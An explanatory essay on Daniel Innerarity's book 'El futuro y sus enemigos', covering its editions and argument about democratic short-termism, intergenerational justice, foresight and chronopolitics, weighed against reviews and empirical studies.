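# Daniel Innerarity's "El futuro y sus enemigos" and the democratic governance of the future

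## What is "El futuro y sus enemigos", and who are the future's enemies?

*El futuro y sus enemigos* (in English, *The Future and Its Enemies*) is Daniel Innerarity's 2009 book of political philosophy about how democracies deal with the future. Innerarity, a Spanish political philosopher, holds a research chair at the University of the Basque Country and directs the Instituto de Gobernanza Democrática in San Sebastián. His earlier book *La transformación de la política* won Spain's national essay prize in 2003.

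In the opening pages of *El futuro y sus enemigos*, quoted in a review by Vega Gómez (2010), Innerarity says he aims to contribute to a new theory of "social time", or how a society relates to its future, anticipates it, decides about it and shapes it. Managers deal with what is in front of them, and Innerarity writes in *The Future and Its Enemies* that politicians have a separate job only because they try to govern a less visible future in which the most important things are at stake. A democracy that cannot do this therefore has administration and elections but not much politics.

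### Origin, editions and structure

Innerarity is a Spanish philosopher, but his book came out first in French because it grew out of a course he gave at the University of Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne in the winter of 2008. Navarro Pardiñas (2009) explains this in a review of *Le futur et ses Ennemis*, drawing on the prologue. Flammarion published the French edition in 2008 with a subtitle about moving from the "confiscation" of the future to political hope. Paidós published the Spanish edition on 7 May 2009, subtitled "a defence of political hope", and Stanford University Press published Sandra Kingery's translation, Innerarity's *The Future and Its Enemies* (2012), in July 2012.

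Some of the book's material is older than the course. In May 2007 Innerarity gave a lecture at the Forum Deusto with the same title as the book's last chapter. The printed text, *La construcción política de la esperanza colectiva* (2008), already contains the argument about left and right and the account of hope. So Innerarity seems to have worked out the conclusion before much of the theory of time.

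Navarro Pardiñas counts five chapters in the French edition. The English one has an introduction and eight chapters, and in the contents list of *The future and its enemies* (2012) all but the last have a subtitle beginning "a theory of". Their subjects are:

1. Intergenerational justice: why democracies favour the people now alive, and what those people owe their descendants.
2. Acceleration: why life speeds up while little of importance changes.
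3. Future studies: what anyone can know about the future once prophecy and certain prediction have both failed.
4. Decision: how governments choose when they cannot foresee the results.
5. Responsibility: who answers for harms that have many distant causes, and how to anticipate such harms instead of assigning blame afterwards.
6. Social rhythm: politics as the coordination of the different speeds of markets, media, science, institutions and citizens, which Innerarity calls chronopolitics.
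7. Political contingency: politics in a "post-heroic" society, one that can no longer rely on great leaders, certainties or total projects.
8. Collective hope: what citizens can reasonably hope for after so many disappointments.

The book covers a lot in 126 pages, and two reviewers thought it left questions open. Williston (2014), in a review of *The Future and its Enemies*, finds its theories deeply provocative but thinks they raise more questions than they answer. Iranzo (2009), in *El reloj de la política democrática*, calls the book more a starting point than an end point.

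### After automatic progress

Innerarity's argument starts from the loss of the idea that progress is linear, necessary, irreversible and continuous. Central to that idea, as he describes it in the lecture, was the belief that different kinds of progress drive one another, so that advances in science and technology bring moral and political advances with them. People no longer believe this. Particular fields still advance, but nobody has a general account of how those advances add up to a better society.

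Innerarity points mostly to signs of mood. He says that people meet every new technology with suspicion, politicians make few large promises, and citizens mobilise more readily against something than for it, a condition that the French historian Pierre Rosanvallon called the era of "negative politics". Progressives, who once welcomed change, now distrust innovation in the economy, while conservatives have become the firmest supporters of modernisation. The lecture offers no data for any of this beyond a passing reference to surveys of young people, so it is better read as an interpretation than as an empirical finding.

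Iranzo cites the British philosopher John Gray, who, unlike Innerarity, thinks the modern faith in progress is still very much alive. Gray's main example is the neoconservatism of the George W. Bush administration. Both philosophers think the faith is mistaken. Gray's example does not refute Innerarity, since a government can act on a belief that most of its citizens have dropped. But it weakens his claim that the loss of this belief is an opportunity, because the opportunity is smaller if the people in power still think history is on their side.

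Innerarity treats the loss of a guaranteed future as an opportunity. The belief that history guaranteed the future gave people a reason to submit to it and an excuse for doing nothing. Without that guarantee, what happens depends more on what they do. In a passage quoted in Zafra Víctor's (2011) review of *El futuro y sus enemigos*, Innerarity proposes replacing the fictitious necessity of progress with a "will to progress", a modest commitment to achieve some particular advance in a well-defined field. This makes progress partial and a matter of choice. A government with this kind of will might set out to secure pensions for people who are now at school without needing to believe that it was moving humanity along a set path.

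### The reply to Popper

The title echoes *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), in which the philosopher Karl Popper attacked the doctrine that history follows discoverable laws that can be used to predict its course. Zafra Víctor compares Innerarity's book with the closing pages of Popper's, where Popper argued that history has no purpose or meaning of its own but that human beings can give it both, and that they should stop posing as prophets and become the makers of their own fate. Innerarity's will to progress is nearly the same idea.

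Zafra Víctor also sees a parallel in the two philosophers' views on change. Popper distrusted reformers who want to rebuild society from scratch, and Innerarity distrusts a politics that treats everything as urgent, because then nobody can tell what needs changing from what ought to stay. Zafra Víctor thinks these are much the same mistake, because learning requires some things to stay the same while others change.

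Innerarity and Popper had different opponents. Popper was writing against people who claimed to know where history was heading. By 2007 Innerarity saw few such people, but he found fatalism in a less ambitious form, the advice to adapt to the supposed movement of the world "without discussion, questioning or protest". Someone who gives that advice may have no theory of history, but still treats the direction of change as given. This makes the future's enemies harder to recognise than Popper's, especially as some of them talk about the future all the time.

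### The enemies

Navarro Pardiñas notes that Innerarity looks first for the future's enemies among its apparent friends. The most prominent are people who praise innovation. Innerarity objects that when they speak of the future they mean new technology and expanding markets, and leave out social innovation, changes in how people live and govern themselves together. Desroches (2009), in *La politique du temps*, describes the same target as a bad rhetoric that trivializes the future. Desroches also reports the qualification that forecasters often fail, but that their failures are a reason to think about the future differently rather than to stop thinking about it.

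A related error is to equate the future with speed. Innerarity argues that fast change can be bad and that slow change need not be. The lecture traces the error partly to a change of vocabulary, in which "movement" and "competitiveness" have replaced "progress" and "revolution", and "revolutionary" is now a word used by advertisers and managers. Much of this movement is what Innerarity calls false mobility, constant change that leaves the essentials as they were. Williston observes that Innerarity has no more faith in deliberate deceleration, such as the slow food movement, than in a "flight forward". In the English edition's words, the urgent task for democracies is "not to accelerate social processes but to recuperate the future".

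The broadest group of enemies includes everyone who treats the future as already fixed. In the lecture, Innerarity defines politics as the attempt to "civilise" the future, and says it must prevent the past from determining the future, ideology from monopolising it, and administration from leaving it to inertia. Navarro Pardiñas adds people who surrender to the natural movement of things. Innerarity wants the future treated instead as a hypothesis and a space of freedom. This means that things could be otherwise, but not that anything is possible, since some options really are closed.

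Innerarity has kept to this idea. The opening part of his *El futuro de la democracia* (2026) presents democracy as a system that puts the future in people's hands, and the danger as present decisions that nobody will be able to change later. Iranzo objects that the word "civilise" revives the nineteenth-century contrast between the civilised and the barbarian, which the "war on terror" had brought back into use. The lecture does little to answer this objection, since Innerarity speaks there of occupying future time, though with desires and expectations rather than armies and colonists.

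These are habits of thought, and one person can have all of them. A minister who tells voters that the country must adopt new technology faster because the change is coming anyway reduces the future to technology, confuses it with speed and treats it as already settled.

### Reality without hope, hope without reality

Williston says more bluntly that the future's enemies are on both the left and the right. This comes from the last chapter, where Innerarity asks why politics has lost its energy. He thinks the trouble started when the two sides accepted a division of territory, earlier than the surrender to realism or the abandonment of utopia for which commentators usually blame politicians. The right manages reality and efficiency but has no hope, while the left has a monopoly on unreality, where it can enjoy its hopes, values and utopias without competition.

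This arrangement lasts partly because it is comfortable. The right can modernise without much thought because the left's vague utopianism will never seriously inconvenience it. It can even get by with some difficulties over values, as long as the left has difficulties with reality. The charge of utopianism is consistent with the earlier picture of pessimistic progressives and eager conservatives, because a person can place every hope in a different world and for that reason expect nothing good from the changes under way in this one.

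Zafra Víctor supplies some of the history that the chapter lacks. In this account, social democrats spent decades managing and reforming capitalism day to day while still speaking of a classless society, which worked until they could no longer justify the gap between the two. Keynesian economics had hidden the problem for about thirty years by giving left-wing governments a respectable programme in place of ideas of their own. This history supports Innerarity's charge against the left but offers much less evidence about the right.

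Innerarity's argument suggests that he objects to how the left and right have divided the work between them, and he need not abolish the distinction to fix that. Stanford University Press nevertheless advertises the book as declaring the divide redundant. Vega Gómez doubts this with good reason, since Innerarity advises the left in particular to drop its excessive hostility to markets and globalisation, which makes sense only if a left still exists. Williston goes further and reads the task of recovering the future as falling mainly to the left, because the right already controls what counts as political reality.

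Innerarity's remedy is to describe reality better. He counts as real the present facts, the possibilities they contain, what is impossible only for now, and whatever remains undetermined. Self-styled realists get reality wrong because they leave most of this out. In the lecture, he asks which is more real, climate change or this summer's heat. Someone who answers "the heat" has described only what is in front of them. If Innerarity is right, the left should stop appealing to a better world elsewhere and contest the right's description of this one.

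That puts Innerarity at odds with the American philosopher Richard Rorty. In Innerarity's account, Rorty held that nobody can renew a country's politics by describing facts. Instead, they must describe the country as they passionately hope it will become, and be more loyal to that dream than to the country they wake up in each morning. Innerarity calls this opposition between facts and hope lethal. It implies that knowledge paralyses people and that only desire moves them, especially desire that has little to do with the facts. Only people who did not know how hard history has been, or who chose to forget it, could then have hope.

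Innerarity wants people to keep hoping despite that knowledge. He thinks they can have both, unlike cynics, who have replaced hope with knowledge, or the deluded, who have done the reverse. People with what he calls democratic hope have been disappointed enough to be wary of promises, but they still aim for the best. Iranzo sees a similarity to Reinhold Niebuhr, the American theologian who distinguished a politics of hope from a politics of illusion in the 1940s. Because Niebuhr was a major figure in political realism, Iranzo finds it odd that Innerarity is so dismissive of that tradition.

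The reply to Rorty is only partly successful, I think it fair to say of any reply that rests on a definition.

As Innerarity himself reports it, Rorty's point is about what moves people to act, and two citizens can agree on every fact and still want different things. Innerarity can answer that a description that includes open possibilities already gives people something to want. But there are a great many open possibilities, and describing them does not settle which to pursue.

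Zafra Víctor objects that only people who already have a project notice the promising signs in the present, so the better description depends on convictions that it cannot supply. Zafra Víctor recalls Max Weber's remark that people achieve the possible only by having imagined the impossible, and Machiavelli's archer, who aims above the target in order to hit it. A left that trimmed its principles to what looked feasible in the short term would be like the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Zafra Víctor advises describing reality carefully while keeping the distant goal in view, so as to know how far away it is.

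## Why does Innerarity say that democracies are short-sighted and unfair to future people?

Any government finds it hard to keep a distant goal in view, and Innerarity thinks democracies find it especially hard. He calls the problem the "tyranny of the present" in *El futuro de las sociedades democráticas*, an essay that shares its title and key passages with the book's first chapter. Current voters, the current term of office and the latest emergency take up all the attention, and nobody looks after the distant future. He gives five causes: social life has sped up, elections are held every few years, voters and pollsters discount the future, electorates are ageing, and organised interests press their claims while nobody lobbies for future people.

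Innerarity also thinks this neglect is unjust. Political scientists can test whether democracies neglect the future, and they have tested much of this claim since 2009. But whether the neglect wrongs anyone depends on what living people owe to people who do not exist yet.

### Speed without change

Innerarity argues that the faster a society moves, the less far ahead it can see. Strategy requires time to wait, think and compare options before committing, and acceleration takes that time away. People lose the ability to shape the future deliberately, even though acceleration seems to bring it closer. Meanwhile, their actions affect a more distant future than ever. A cabinet might rush to approve a nuclear reactor to meet next month's budget deadline, even though the reactor's waste will stay dangerous for thousands of years.

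In the book's chapter on acceleration, *The Temporal Landscape of Contemporary Society*, Innerarity distinguishes faster technology, faster social change and a faster pace of life, and argues that together they produce false mobility. In the lecture, he traces this to a change in the idea of progress, which used to combine a goal with movement towards it. He thinks the goal has gone but the movement continues, so people still feel obliged to speed up but can't judge whether they have got anywhere. A small example of false mobility would be a ministry that reorganises itself after every election but keeps giving the same grants to the same people.

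Acceleration is the hardest of the five causes to test, since Innerarity offers no measure of social speed. *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (Ogami, 2024) reviewed 57 studies of when democracies accept losses now for larger benefits later. The explanations it found most often in the literature were elections, voters' preferences, interest groups and the absence of future people, and acceleration was not among them.

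### The electoral calendar

Most democracies hold a general election about every four years, and a party's overriding aim is to win the next one. In Innerarity's account, governments therefore handle each problem in whatever way helps, or at least does not hurt, their chances at the next election. They postpone problems that do not fit this timetable until they have no choice. He thinks this reduces the general interest, which extends over time, to what current voters want. Only a longer view can justify a pension reform or a new energy system, which loses votes now and brings benefits under a later government.

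Ogami reviews studies with conflicting findings on how the timing of elections affects long-term policy. One found that democracies pass more climate laws than other countries, but markedly fewer in election years. Another, covering 125 countries, found that ruling parties produce fewer environmental rules in the year before a legislative election. But members of the US House of Representatives were more likely to vote for environmental measures before an election, even if they had taken large donations from the oil and gas industry. Canadian local politicians were no more reluctant to invest in infrastructure when an election was close.

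Politicians' fear of losing the next election seems to matter more than its date. With some exceptions, Ogami finds that politicians accept short-term sacrifices more readily when their seats are safe, or when their party can expect a share of power whoever wins. The four-year term may therefore be the wrong thing to blame. A government that expected to lose office after eight years and have its successor undo its work would have much the same reason to avoid reforms that require such sacrifices.

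### The double discount

Candidates compete only for the approval of people who vote here and now. Innerarity describes politicians as chasing the latest poll, following the same just-in-time logic as retail. The polls reflect people's habit of giving less weight to things the further off they are. He does not think this habit is wholly irrational, because people do not know what the future will be like or whether they will live to see it.

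Innerarity says that voters discount the future twice. They give a benefit less weight because it comes later, and less again because other people will receive it. The essay has no formula for this, but an example with invented numbers shows why it matters. Suppose a project costs 100 now and yields 300 in 30 years. A voter who discounts at 3% a year divides the 300 by 1.03^30, or about 2.43, and values the benefit at about 124. If the voter also counts benefits to other people at half their value, that falls to about 62, which is less than the project costs.

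| How the voter counts the benefit (invented figures) | Value today | Worth a cost of 100? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No discount | 300 | Yes |
| Discount for time only | about 124 | Yes |
| Discount for other people only | 150 | Yes |
| Both discounts | about 62 | No |

The project is worth doing under either discount alone, but not under both. With these figures, a voter who discounts for time has to count other people's benefits at about 81% or more of their value for the project to pass.

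Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, came close to testing this directly. In April 2023 he asked 2,405 people in the United Kingdom to choose between pairs of imaginary life-saving policies. The policies varied at random in cost, policy area, number of lives saved and delay before the benefit arrived. Some respondents saw the delay in years, and others read that the benefit would come within their lifetime, after it or long after it.

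People did prefer earlier benefits. Respondents were 8 percentage points less likely to choose a policy if its benefits would arrive shortly after their death rather than during their life, and 14 points less likely if the benefits would arrive long after their death. But Barnfield found little sign that support dropped sharply at the end of respondents' lives and then levelled off, as it should have if they mainly cared about what they would live to see. The number of lives saved also mattered much more than the timing, and people preferred a large benefit later to a small one sooner.

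There is good evidence that people value benefits less the later they come, but much less evidence that they discount them further when they come after their own lifetime. However, Barnfield's respondents were spending imaginary public money, and people may be more selfish with their own.

Distrust could produce the same votes. In an American experiment, Jacobs and Matthews (*Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, 2012) found that uncertainty about the long term accounted for much of the public's bias towards the present. Respondents doubted that the policy would work as described, or that governments would keep their promises. In the invented example, a voter who cares fully about future people but gives the government a 50% chance of delivering also arrives at 62. Innerarity's explanation implies that voters need to care more about other people. If distrust is the cause, governments need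 to become more believable instead, which may be easier to achieve.

Voters may also misjudge one another. *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2025) concludes that concern for later generations is widespread in the United States but that people underestimate how common it is. In a 2026 account in the Miami Herald, the researchers report that Americans on average feel at least some moral concern for people about 28 generations ahead, or roughly 700 years, but guess that other people's concern extends only about 21 generations. "Some moral concern" is a weak standard, and expressing it in a survey requires no sacrifice. Still, a politician who shares the mistaken guess will underestimate how popular long-term policies are.

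### Older voters

Innerarity expects pensioners to dominate electorates in the coming decades. He says that when they think about the future, they have in mind the size and security of their own pensions, not responsibility towards other people.

Vlandas's *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia* (2023) makes a similar case with far more evidence. Retired people live on pensions and savings instead of wages, have less time left to benefit from public investment, and vote more than the young. Surveys in many countries show that they are more protective of pensions and less keen on education spending. Vlandas argues that governments respond by spending more on pensions and less on schools and families, and that this reduces economic growth. *Population Ageing, Voting and Political Agendas* (Barilari, Mastrorocco and Paradisi, 2025) also finds that party manifestos have shifted towards subjects that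 appeal to older voters, especially retirement.

*Ageing equally* disputes this causal claim. It argues that pressure from older voters is generally not why governments adopt policies that favour the old and under-invest in the young. Observers make an "attribution error" when they assume that social policy follows from what the electorate demands.

Defending one's pension is also different from opposing long-term investment. *Responsibility to future generations*, which uses four surveys covering 34 countries, finds a negligible correlation between age and concern for future generations. *Time Preference and Tax Burden Acceptance* (2026) helps explain why the results vary so much. Among the most patient respondents, older people accepted higher taxes than younger people did. But impatience reduced acceptance more the older respondents were, and the effect was somewhat larger when the benefits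 would arrive later.

*Family matters* (2025), a large survey of British adults, finds that older people are more likely to back spending on education, childcare and housing if they think their younger relatives are struggling financially. Innerarity has good reason to say that older voters look after their pensions, but he goes beyond the evidence if he means that an older electorate must care less about what happens after its members die.

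### Organised interests, and three policies

The last of the five causes is that democracies respond to anyone who can make trouble. Organised groups can do this, so governments tend to accommodate them one at a time and put off larger reforms. Future people cannot strike, donate or threaten to vote for someone else.

The record on lobbying is more varied than this suggests. Ogami reports that fossil fuel companies have often delayed climate action, but that firms that expect to gain from climate policies lobby for them. High-income democracies that routinely include employers and unions in policymaking have tended to adopt stricter climate policies, probably because those involved can bargain over compensation for the losers. In pension reform, an interest group is more likely to accept a costly long-term solution when rival groups have the power to stop it from pushing the cost onto them.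 Future people have no such power, so by the same logic they are the easiest group to push costs onto. The mechanism behind Innerarity's point is clearer in this research than in his own essay.

Innerarity does see improvement. The word "sustainability" has become extremely popular, and groups now campaign for a desirable future. But he thinks that in three areas, governments still ease burdens on people today by shifting them to future people.

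Democratic governments still pay for much of their spending with debt instead of taxes, although the stability rules that European Union countries adopted for monetary union seem to Innerarity a sign of a change in attitude. Governments also struggle to balance the pension claims of people who are retired, or nearly so, against those of future pensioners, some of whom are too young to vote. He finds the most progress in environmental policy, but even there governments act mainly on dangers that already threaten them, and find it much harder to ask for sacrifices that would prevent damage nobody can see yet.

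The budget example is weaker than it looks, because whether borrowing harms future people depends on what the money buys. One study in Ogami's review found that when rich countries tighten their budgets, they cut the share of spending that goes to infrastructure and research, while education and childcare hold up better. A government that borrows less can therefore leave future people with less debt but worse railways.

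### Are other regimes more far-sighted?

Innerarity asks whether democracy in its present form can look far enough ahead. He does not suggest that dictators would do better, and he cites the planning dictatorships as governments that imposed long-term plans by force. Other people have argued for autocracy, saying that a ruler who doesn't have to win elections can be patient.

In *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025) answer "probably not". They combined six indicators into a measure of "long-term benevolence" for more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. After adjusting for other differences between countries, they found that democracies scored more than 0.85 standard deviations higher in every decade. Singapore was the only autocracy among the top 20 countries in the 2010s.

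Half of the indicators, though, measure whether political leaders give reasons, appeal to the common good and respect counterarguments, and democracies could be expected to do well on those. The other three cover public goods, education and health, which benefit people alive now as well as future people. Millemaci and colleagues report that most of their results hold with fewer indicators, but the measure still reflects how governments treat their current citizens more than how they treat future people.

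Climate policy is a more direct test, because most of the benefit comes later. Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025), in *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?*, describe robust evidence that liberal democracies have stricter climate policies than autocracies at similar income levels, but add that virtually none is doing enough to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. Their own study, of 160 countries from 1991 to 2022, found no evidence that countries weaken their climate efforts when they become less democratic. This raises some doubt about whether democracy itself causes the better record, although Bernauer and Böhmelt counted adopted policies and could not detect those that governments quietly dropped.

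In *Democracy and Future Generations*, on the Blog of the APA, Iñigo González-Ricoy, a political philosopher at the University of Barcelona, accepts that democracies do better than autocracies on forests, public finances and early education but still have a built-in bias towards the short term. Innerarity's diagnosis works as a criticism of democracies measured against what the future needs, but it gives no support for replacing them.

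### The coalition of the living

Innerarity thinks it is unjust that people now alive share an advantage at the expense of those who come after them. He calls this the "coalition of the living" and compares it to colonialism, in which "we" prosper while outsiders bear the burden. Kant found it strange that earlier generations should toil for the benefit of later ones. Innerarity thinks later generations now work for the living instead, without having agreed to it.

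Around 1800, revolutionaries such as Condorcet, Jefferson and Thomas Paine attacked the power of the dead over the living, and reformers argued over inheritance laws that tied up property for generations. Innerarity suggests that the living may now have the same kind of power over their descendants.

As a remedy, Innerarity proposes extending the social contract to future people. The social contract is the idea that political obligations rest on terms that everyone could agree to. But contracts usually involve an exchange, and people living in 2150 can do nothing for or against people living now, so a bargain between them would be completely one-sided.

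Innerarity therefore turns to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that responsibility for the future comes from power and does not depend on getting anything back. People's everyday actions now affect others who are far away and whom nobody has consulted, and Jonas thought this was enough to create a duty to consider them. A parent has the same kind of duty to a newborn child.

Jonas explains why there is a duty, and Innerarity takes a test of its limits from the German legal scholar Ulrich Preuss. Preuss's rule, modelled on Kant, is that people may restrict future generations' freedom for the sake of their own self-determination only as far as they would have accepted the same restriction from earlier generations. Someone who wants to bury nuclear waste should ask whether they would have put up with their great-grandparents leaving them a site to guard. The rule brings back a kind of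 reciprocity, since everyone has ancestors as well as descendants. Its weakness is that it depends on what the person applying it would tolerate, so it may allow a voter who would not mind inheriting a large debt to leave one.

Philosophers have also asked whether these policies can wrong future people. Suppose a government puts off climate policy for 30 years. The delay changes how people live and whom they meet, so different children are born. The people of 2150 cannot say that the delay made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. González-Ricoy thinks most philosophers believe this "non-identity" problem can be overcome, for example by giving rights to future people as a class, whoever they turn out to be. The problem affects Preuss's rule less than it affects the language of theft and expropriation that Innerarity also uses, because the rule limits what the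 living may do without having to identify a victim.

### Why not simply leave them free?

If the living dominate the future, an obvious answer is for them to stop, and Jefferson held something like this view. In an 1813 letter, he compared each generation to a separate nation, which may bind itself but has no more right to bind the next generation than to bind the inhabitants of another country. He even considered whether each generation should have to approve every law afresh. Innerarity sees a similar view in the moral philosopher Peter Singer, who asks whether our descendants will value wilderness or be happier in air-conditioned shopping centres, playing computer games we could not understand.

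Innerarity agrees that later people must be able to revise what they inherit, but he thinks comparing generations to separate nations is too abstract. Generations overlap, with no clear line between them. A law passed today binds pensioners, workers and schoolchildren at once, and some of the children will still be living under it in 80 years. Jefferson's generation could also reject the past without worrying much about the future, because it believed in progress. People who have lost that belief cannot assume things will turn out well if they merely stand aside.

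People living today cannot leave every decision to later generations, who can choose only among the options that still exist. Some decisions must be made now so that later people can choose, which Innerarity calls the paradox of respect between generations. For example, if people want their grandchildren to be free to decide how much to fish, their country has to limit its catch while there are still fish. The living will shape the future whatever they do, and they owe a justification for how they do it.

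This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that doing nothing is neutral, but it is less helpful for deciding which options to keep. A valley can remain a wilderness or become a reservoir, and either choice deprives somebody of something. To decide which loss matters more, the living need some idea of what later people will want, and Innerarity admits that nobody can check this. Future people cannot vote or answer polls. Methods for calculating fair shares between generations rely heavily on hypotheses, and no one has the authority to speak for all future generations.

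González-Ricoy adds that future people will disagree among themselves, as people do now. He also reports the philosopher Anja Karnein's worry that anyone claiming to represent future people could use the position to pursue their own agenda, since future people cannot contradict them.

Innerarity answers that not knowing what future people will want does not excuse the living from weighing the consequences as best they can. How much this ignorance matters depends on the decision. A government can safely assume that people in 2150 will want clean water and a climate they can live in, and it can protect both without knowing what else they will want. Singer's choice between wilderness and shopping centres is much harder, and a government that claims to know which one future people will prefer is probably describing its own preference.

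## How would Innerarity have democracies govern a future they cannot know?

Governments have to make long-term decisions even when they cannot know what will happen or what future generations will want. The middle chapters of the English edition of Innerarity's book are about how to do this.

These chapters are rather abstract, and Williston notes that the book has few examples. Innerarity fills some of the gaps in a 2020 book on complex democracy, where he reuses parts of *El futuro y sus enemigos* and discusses institutions more fully.

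### Foresight without prediction

Innerarity's first proposal is foresight (*prospectiva* in Spanish), the organised study of possible futures. It involves describing several things that could happen, estimating how likely each is, and considering what a government could do about them now, whereas a prediction names a single outcome. In the 2020 book, Innerarity says that foresight admits the uncertainty that prediction denies, and that being ready to correct an estimate is as rational as making one.

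Innerarity argues that extrapolating from experience is not enough, because "best practices" are always the ones that worked best in the past and the next crisis may be nothing like the last one. Somebody therefore has to imagine crises that have not happened yet. His book, which he finished in August 2019, lists eight sources of crises that he says are sure to come, including climate change, energy supply and pandemics. He writes that the only open questions were when and how they would arrive and which tools would deal with them best. Covid-19 appeared within months. He had not predicted it, and a health ministry could have stockpiled masks without a prediction, but it would have needed a reason to put pandemics ahead of the other seven sources, which a list does not provide.

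In his essay on democratic societies, Innerarity finds the prehistory of foresight in the Book of Genesis, where Joseph interprets the pharaoh's dreams and saves Egypt from famine. Modern societies can't rely on one man's vision as Egypt did, and have to get their knowledge of the future collectively, through research and public deliberation. Innerarity argues that this is because the future is uncertain but also depends on what people do now, which makes it a political as well as a technical matter. Whoever chooses which scenarios to consider strongly influences the debate, so citizens would need a say in that choice too.

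### Policies as hypotheses

Foresight produces options, but somebody still has to choose between them. Innerarity calls his approach "decisionism", a word usually associated with Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Schmitt held that a legal order ultimately rests on a sovereign who decides in an emergency, without any rule to justify the decision. Innerarity agrees that no rule or calculation can settle the hardest choices, but he wants many people to make them together. Iranzo quotes him defining decisionism as "collective deliberation to combat uncertainty".

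Zafra Víctor explains that policies then become something like hypotheses, which a government tests and corrects. Suppose a city thinks that charging drivers will reduce air pollution. It could publish the reduction it expects, introduce the charge for two years, and drop it if pollution does not fall by that much. Without a published expectation, the city could call any result a success.

Treating policies as hypotheses works only for mistakes that a government can undo. Innerarity acknowledges in the 2020 book that some decisions do irreparable damage, and nobody can learn by trial and error from the extinction of a species. Such decisions call for caution in advance, but this approach gives a government no way to decide how much.

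Iranzo complains that Innerarity hardly develops the deliberation that all this depends on. She asks how it would work in practice, especially as he also argues that states are porous and no longer have the final say over much of what affects them. A town can debate its bus routes, but it is harder to organize a debate among the people affected by a financial crisis, because they live in dozens of countries.

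Innerarity takes up this problem in his later work. In 2010 he and Javier Solana, the European Union's former foreign policy chief, organised a conference in San Sebastián on governing global risks. In UNAM's *La humanidad amenazada* (2023), the transcript of a follow-up meeting in Mexico, he complains that governing institutions are too short-term or too local to explore the future properly. His remedy in the 2020 book is for each democracy to let outsiders affected by its decisions argue their case. Future people cannot do that, so citizens have to put themselves in future people's place and debate what those people's interests would be, an idea Innerarity takes from the political theorist Robert Goodin.

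He also explains that because people have limited time and attention, they must at some point stop arguing and vote. The losers can accept the result because they had time to make their case and can reopen the question later. This answer is fuller than the one available to Iranzo, though he says more about how deliberation should end than about who takes part and who sets the agenda. It also works badly for future people, who may find when they reopen the question that the damage has already been done.

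### Responsibility before the harm

People usually assign responsibility after something has gone wrong, by looking for whoever caused it. This works when a driver knocks down a cyclist, but not for a traffic jam, where every driver makes a reasonable choice and together they produce a result that none of them wanted. Innerarity uses the traffic jam as an example of the "tyranny of small decisions", a phrase he takes from the economist Alfred Kahn.

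Innerarity therefore wants responsibility to be mainly forward-looking. It covers what people fail to do and what they cause unintentionally. In a passage Vega Gómez quotes, Innerarity says societies meet this responsibility by building "infrastructures" for managing collective risks, reducing uncertainty and creating trust through supervision. Flood warnings, deposit insurance and food inspection would be examples.

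There is some evidence that this pays. González-Ricoy, in *Legitimidad intergeneracional*, cites an estimate by Healy and Malhotra that each extra dollar spent over eight years on preparing for natural disasters saved $7.37 in damage over the next four.

If people are responsible for every omission and side effect, their responsibility may be too broad to give anyone a specific duty. Shared institutions help because a flood agency, for example, has a defined job, and people can see when it fails. A different problem, raised by Vega Gómez, is that the book never explains how to deal with responsibilities for the past. This matters a great deal in climate policy, where the countries that grew rich by burning coal have an interest in discussing only the future.

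### Keeping different speeds together

Financial markets react in seconds and the news in hours, but a law can take years. Innerarity thinks this mismatch threatens democracy because a fast system can escape political control before a slow parliament has acted, so he wants politics to become chronopolitics. In a passage Iranzo quotes, the tasks of chronopolitics include balancing the speeds of different social systems "as far as possible" and giving society a democratic rhythm. Desroches, who reviewed the French edition, also presents inventing a real chronopolitics as urgent.

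Vega Gómez explains the idea through three images of government. The helmsman steers the ship of state, and the watchmaker imposes a single time on everyone. The orchestra conductor, who fits Innerarity's definition of governing, lets the players keep their own parts but makes sure they play together. A government could do this by slowing a fast process, for example with a waiting period before company takeovers, or by speeding up a slow one, as with emergency approval of a vaccine. The image makes governing look easier than it is, because bond traders, unlike musicians, have not agreed on a score and do not want to follow a conductor.

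Innerarity holds that each kind of problem has its own proper time scale, an idea he credits to Serge Champeau, so chronopolitics does not mean always taking the long view. A bank run requires a response within hours, while a pension system requires one that lasts for decades. González-Ricoy (2016), in *Instituciones intergeneracionales y cortoplacismo político*, adds that policy on nuclear waste may have to look several centuries ahead.

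Innerarity warns that a focus on the long term can also become dictatorial, as it did under central planning. A ruler certain of the goal thirty years away can treat every present objection as an obstacle. He therefore recommends leaving the final goal partly open for some problems, so that intermediate goals can help define it. In 2020 he conceded that authoritarian governments such as China's find it easier to set long-term objectives, but Millemaci and colleagues' comparison of regimes gives little reason to think that autocracies govern better for the long term.

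### The case for modest politics

All of these proposals suit a post-heroic society, which no longer counts on great leaders. Innerarity welcomes such a society because people who expect less from politics are less likely to demand things it cannot deliver. Zafra Víctor reports that Innerarity even values boredom with politics as a sign that people have rich lives outside it. Governments would command less, cooperate more, and move from a "normative" to a "cognitive" style, which roughly means spending less time proclaiming principles and more time learning.

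Zafra Víctor worries that modest politics can easily turn into incrementalism, or "muddling through", in which governments take one small step after another. He accepts that small mistakes are easier to repair. But he argues that if everyone treats the basic principles as settled, parties will only bargain over details, and nobody will ask whether the steps are going in the right direction. A government could raise the retirement age by a month every year, count each increase as a success, and never discuss what a fair pension system would look like. Zafra Víctor calls this danger "error without trial", since a government that has no project to test cannot learn much from its mistakes. He regrets that the book does not discuss it, especially as Innerarity had written well about deliberation elsewhere.

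The 2020 book partly answers this with "commitment devices", arrangements by which governments bind themselves in advance, like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. They include long-term targets, broad agreements between parties, and programmes that later governments would find hard to alter. Innerarity also praises international targets such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which run from 2015 to 2030. Such targets let a government take small steps and still check its direction. But the government must already have agreed on them, and Zafra Víctor argues that this takes convictions which a modest, post-heroic politics may not produce.

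Vega Gómez sees a different risk, a consensual democracy without real political conflict, like the one he associates with the sociologists Ulrich Beck and Anthony Giddens. If politics is mainly about learning, people who disagree can seem not to have learned enough. He does not insist on this criticism, given Innerarity's advice to the left.

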